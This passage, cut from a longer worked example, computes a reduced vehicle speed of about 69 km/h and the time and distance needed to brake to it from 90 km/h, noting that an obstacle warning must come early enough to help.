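which gives 19.1 m/s, or 69 km/h. Slowing to that speed from 90 km/h at a gentle 2 m/s² takes about 3 seconds and 65 m. An obstacle already closer than that needs harder braking, so the monitor has to raise the alarm early enough for the slower speed to help.
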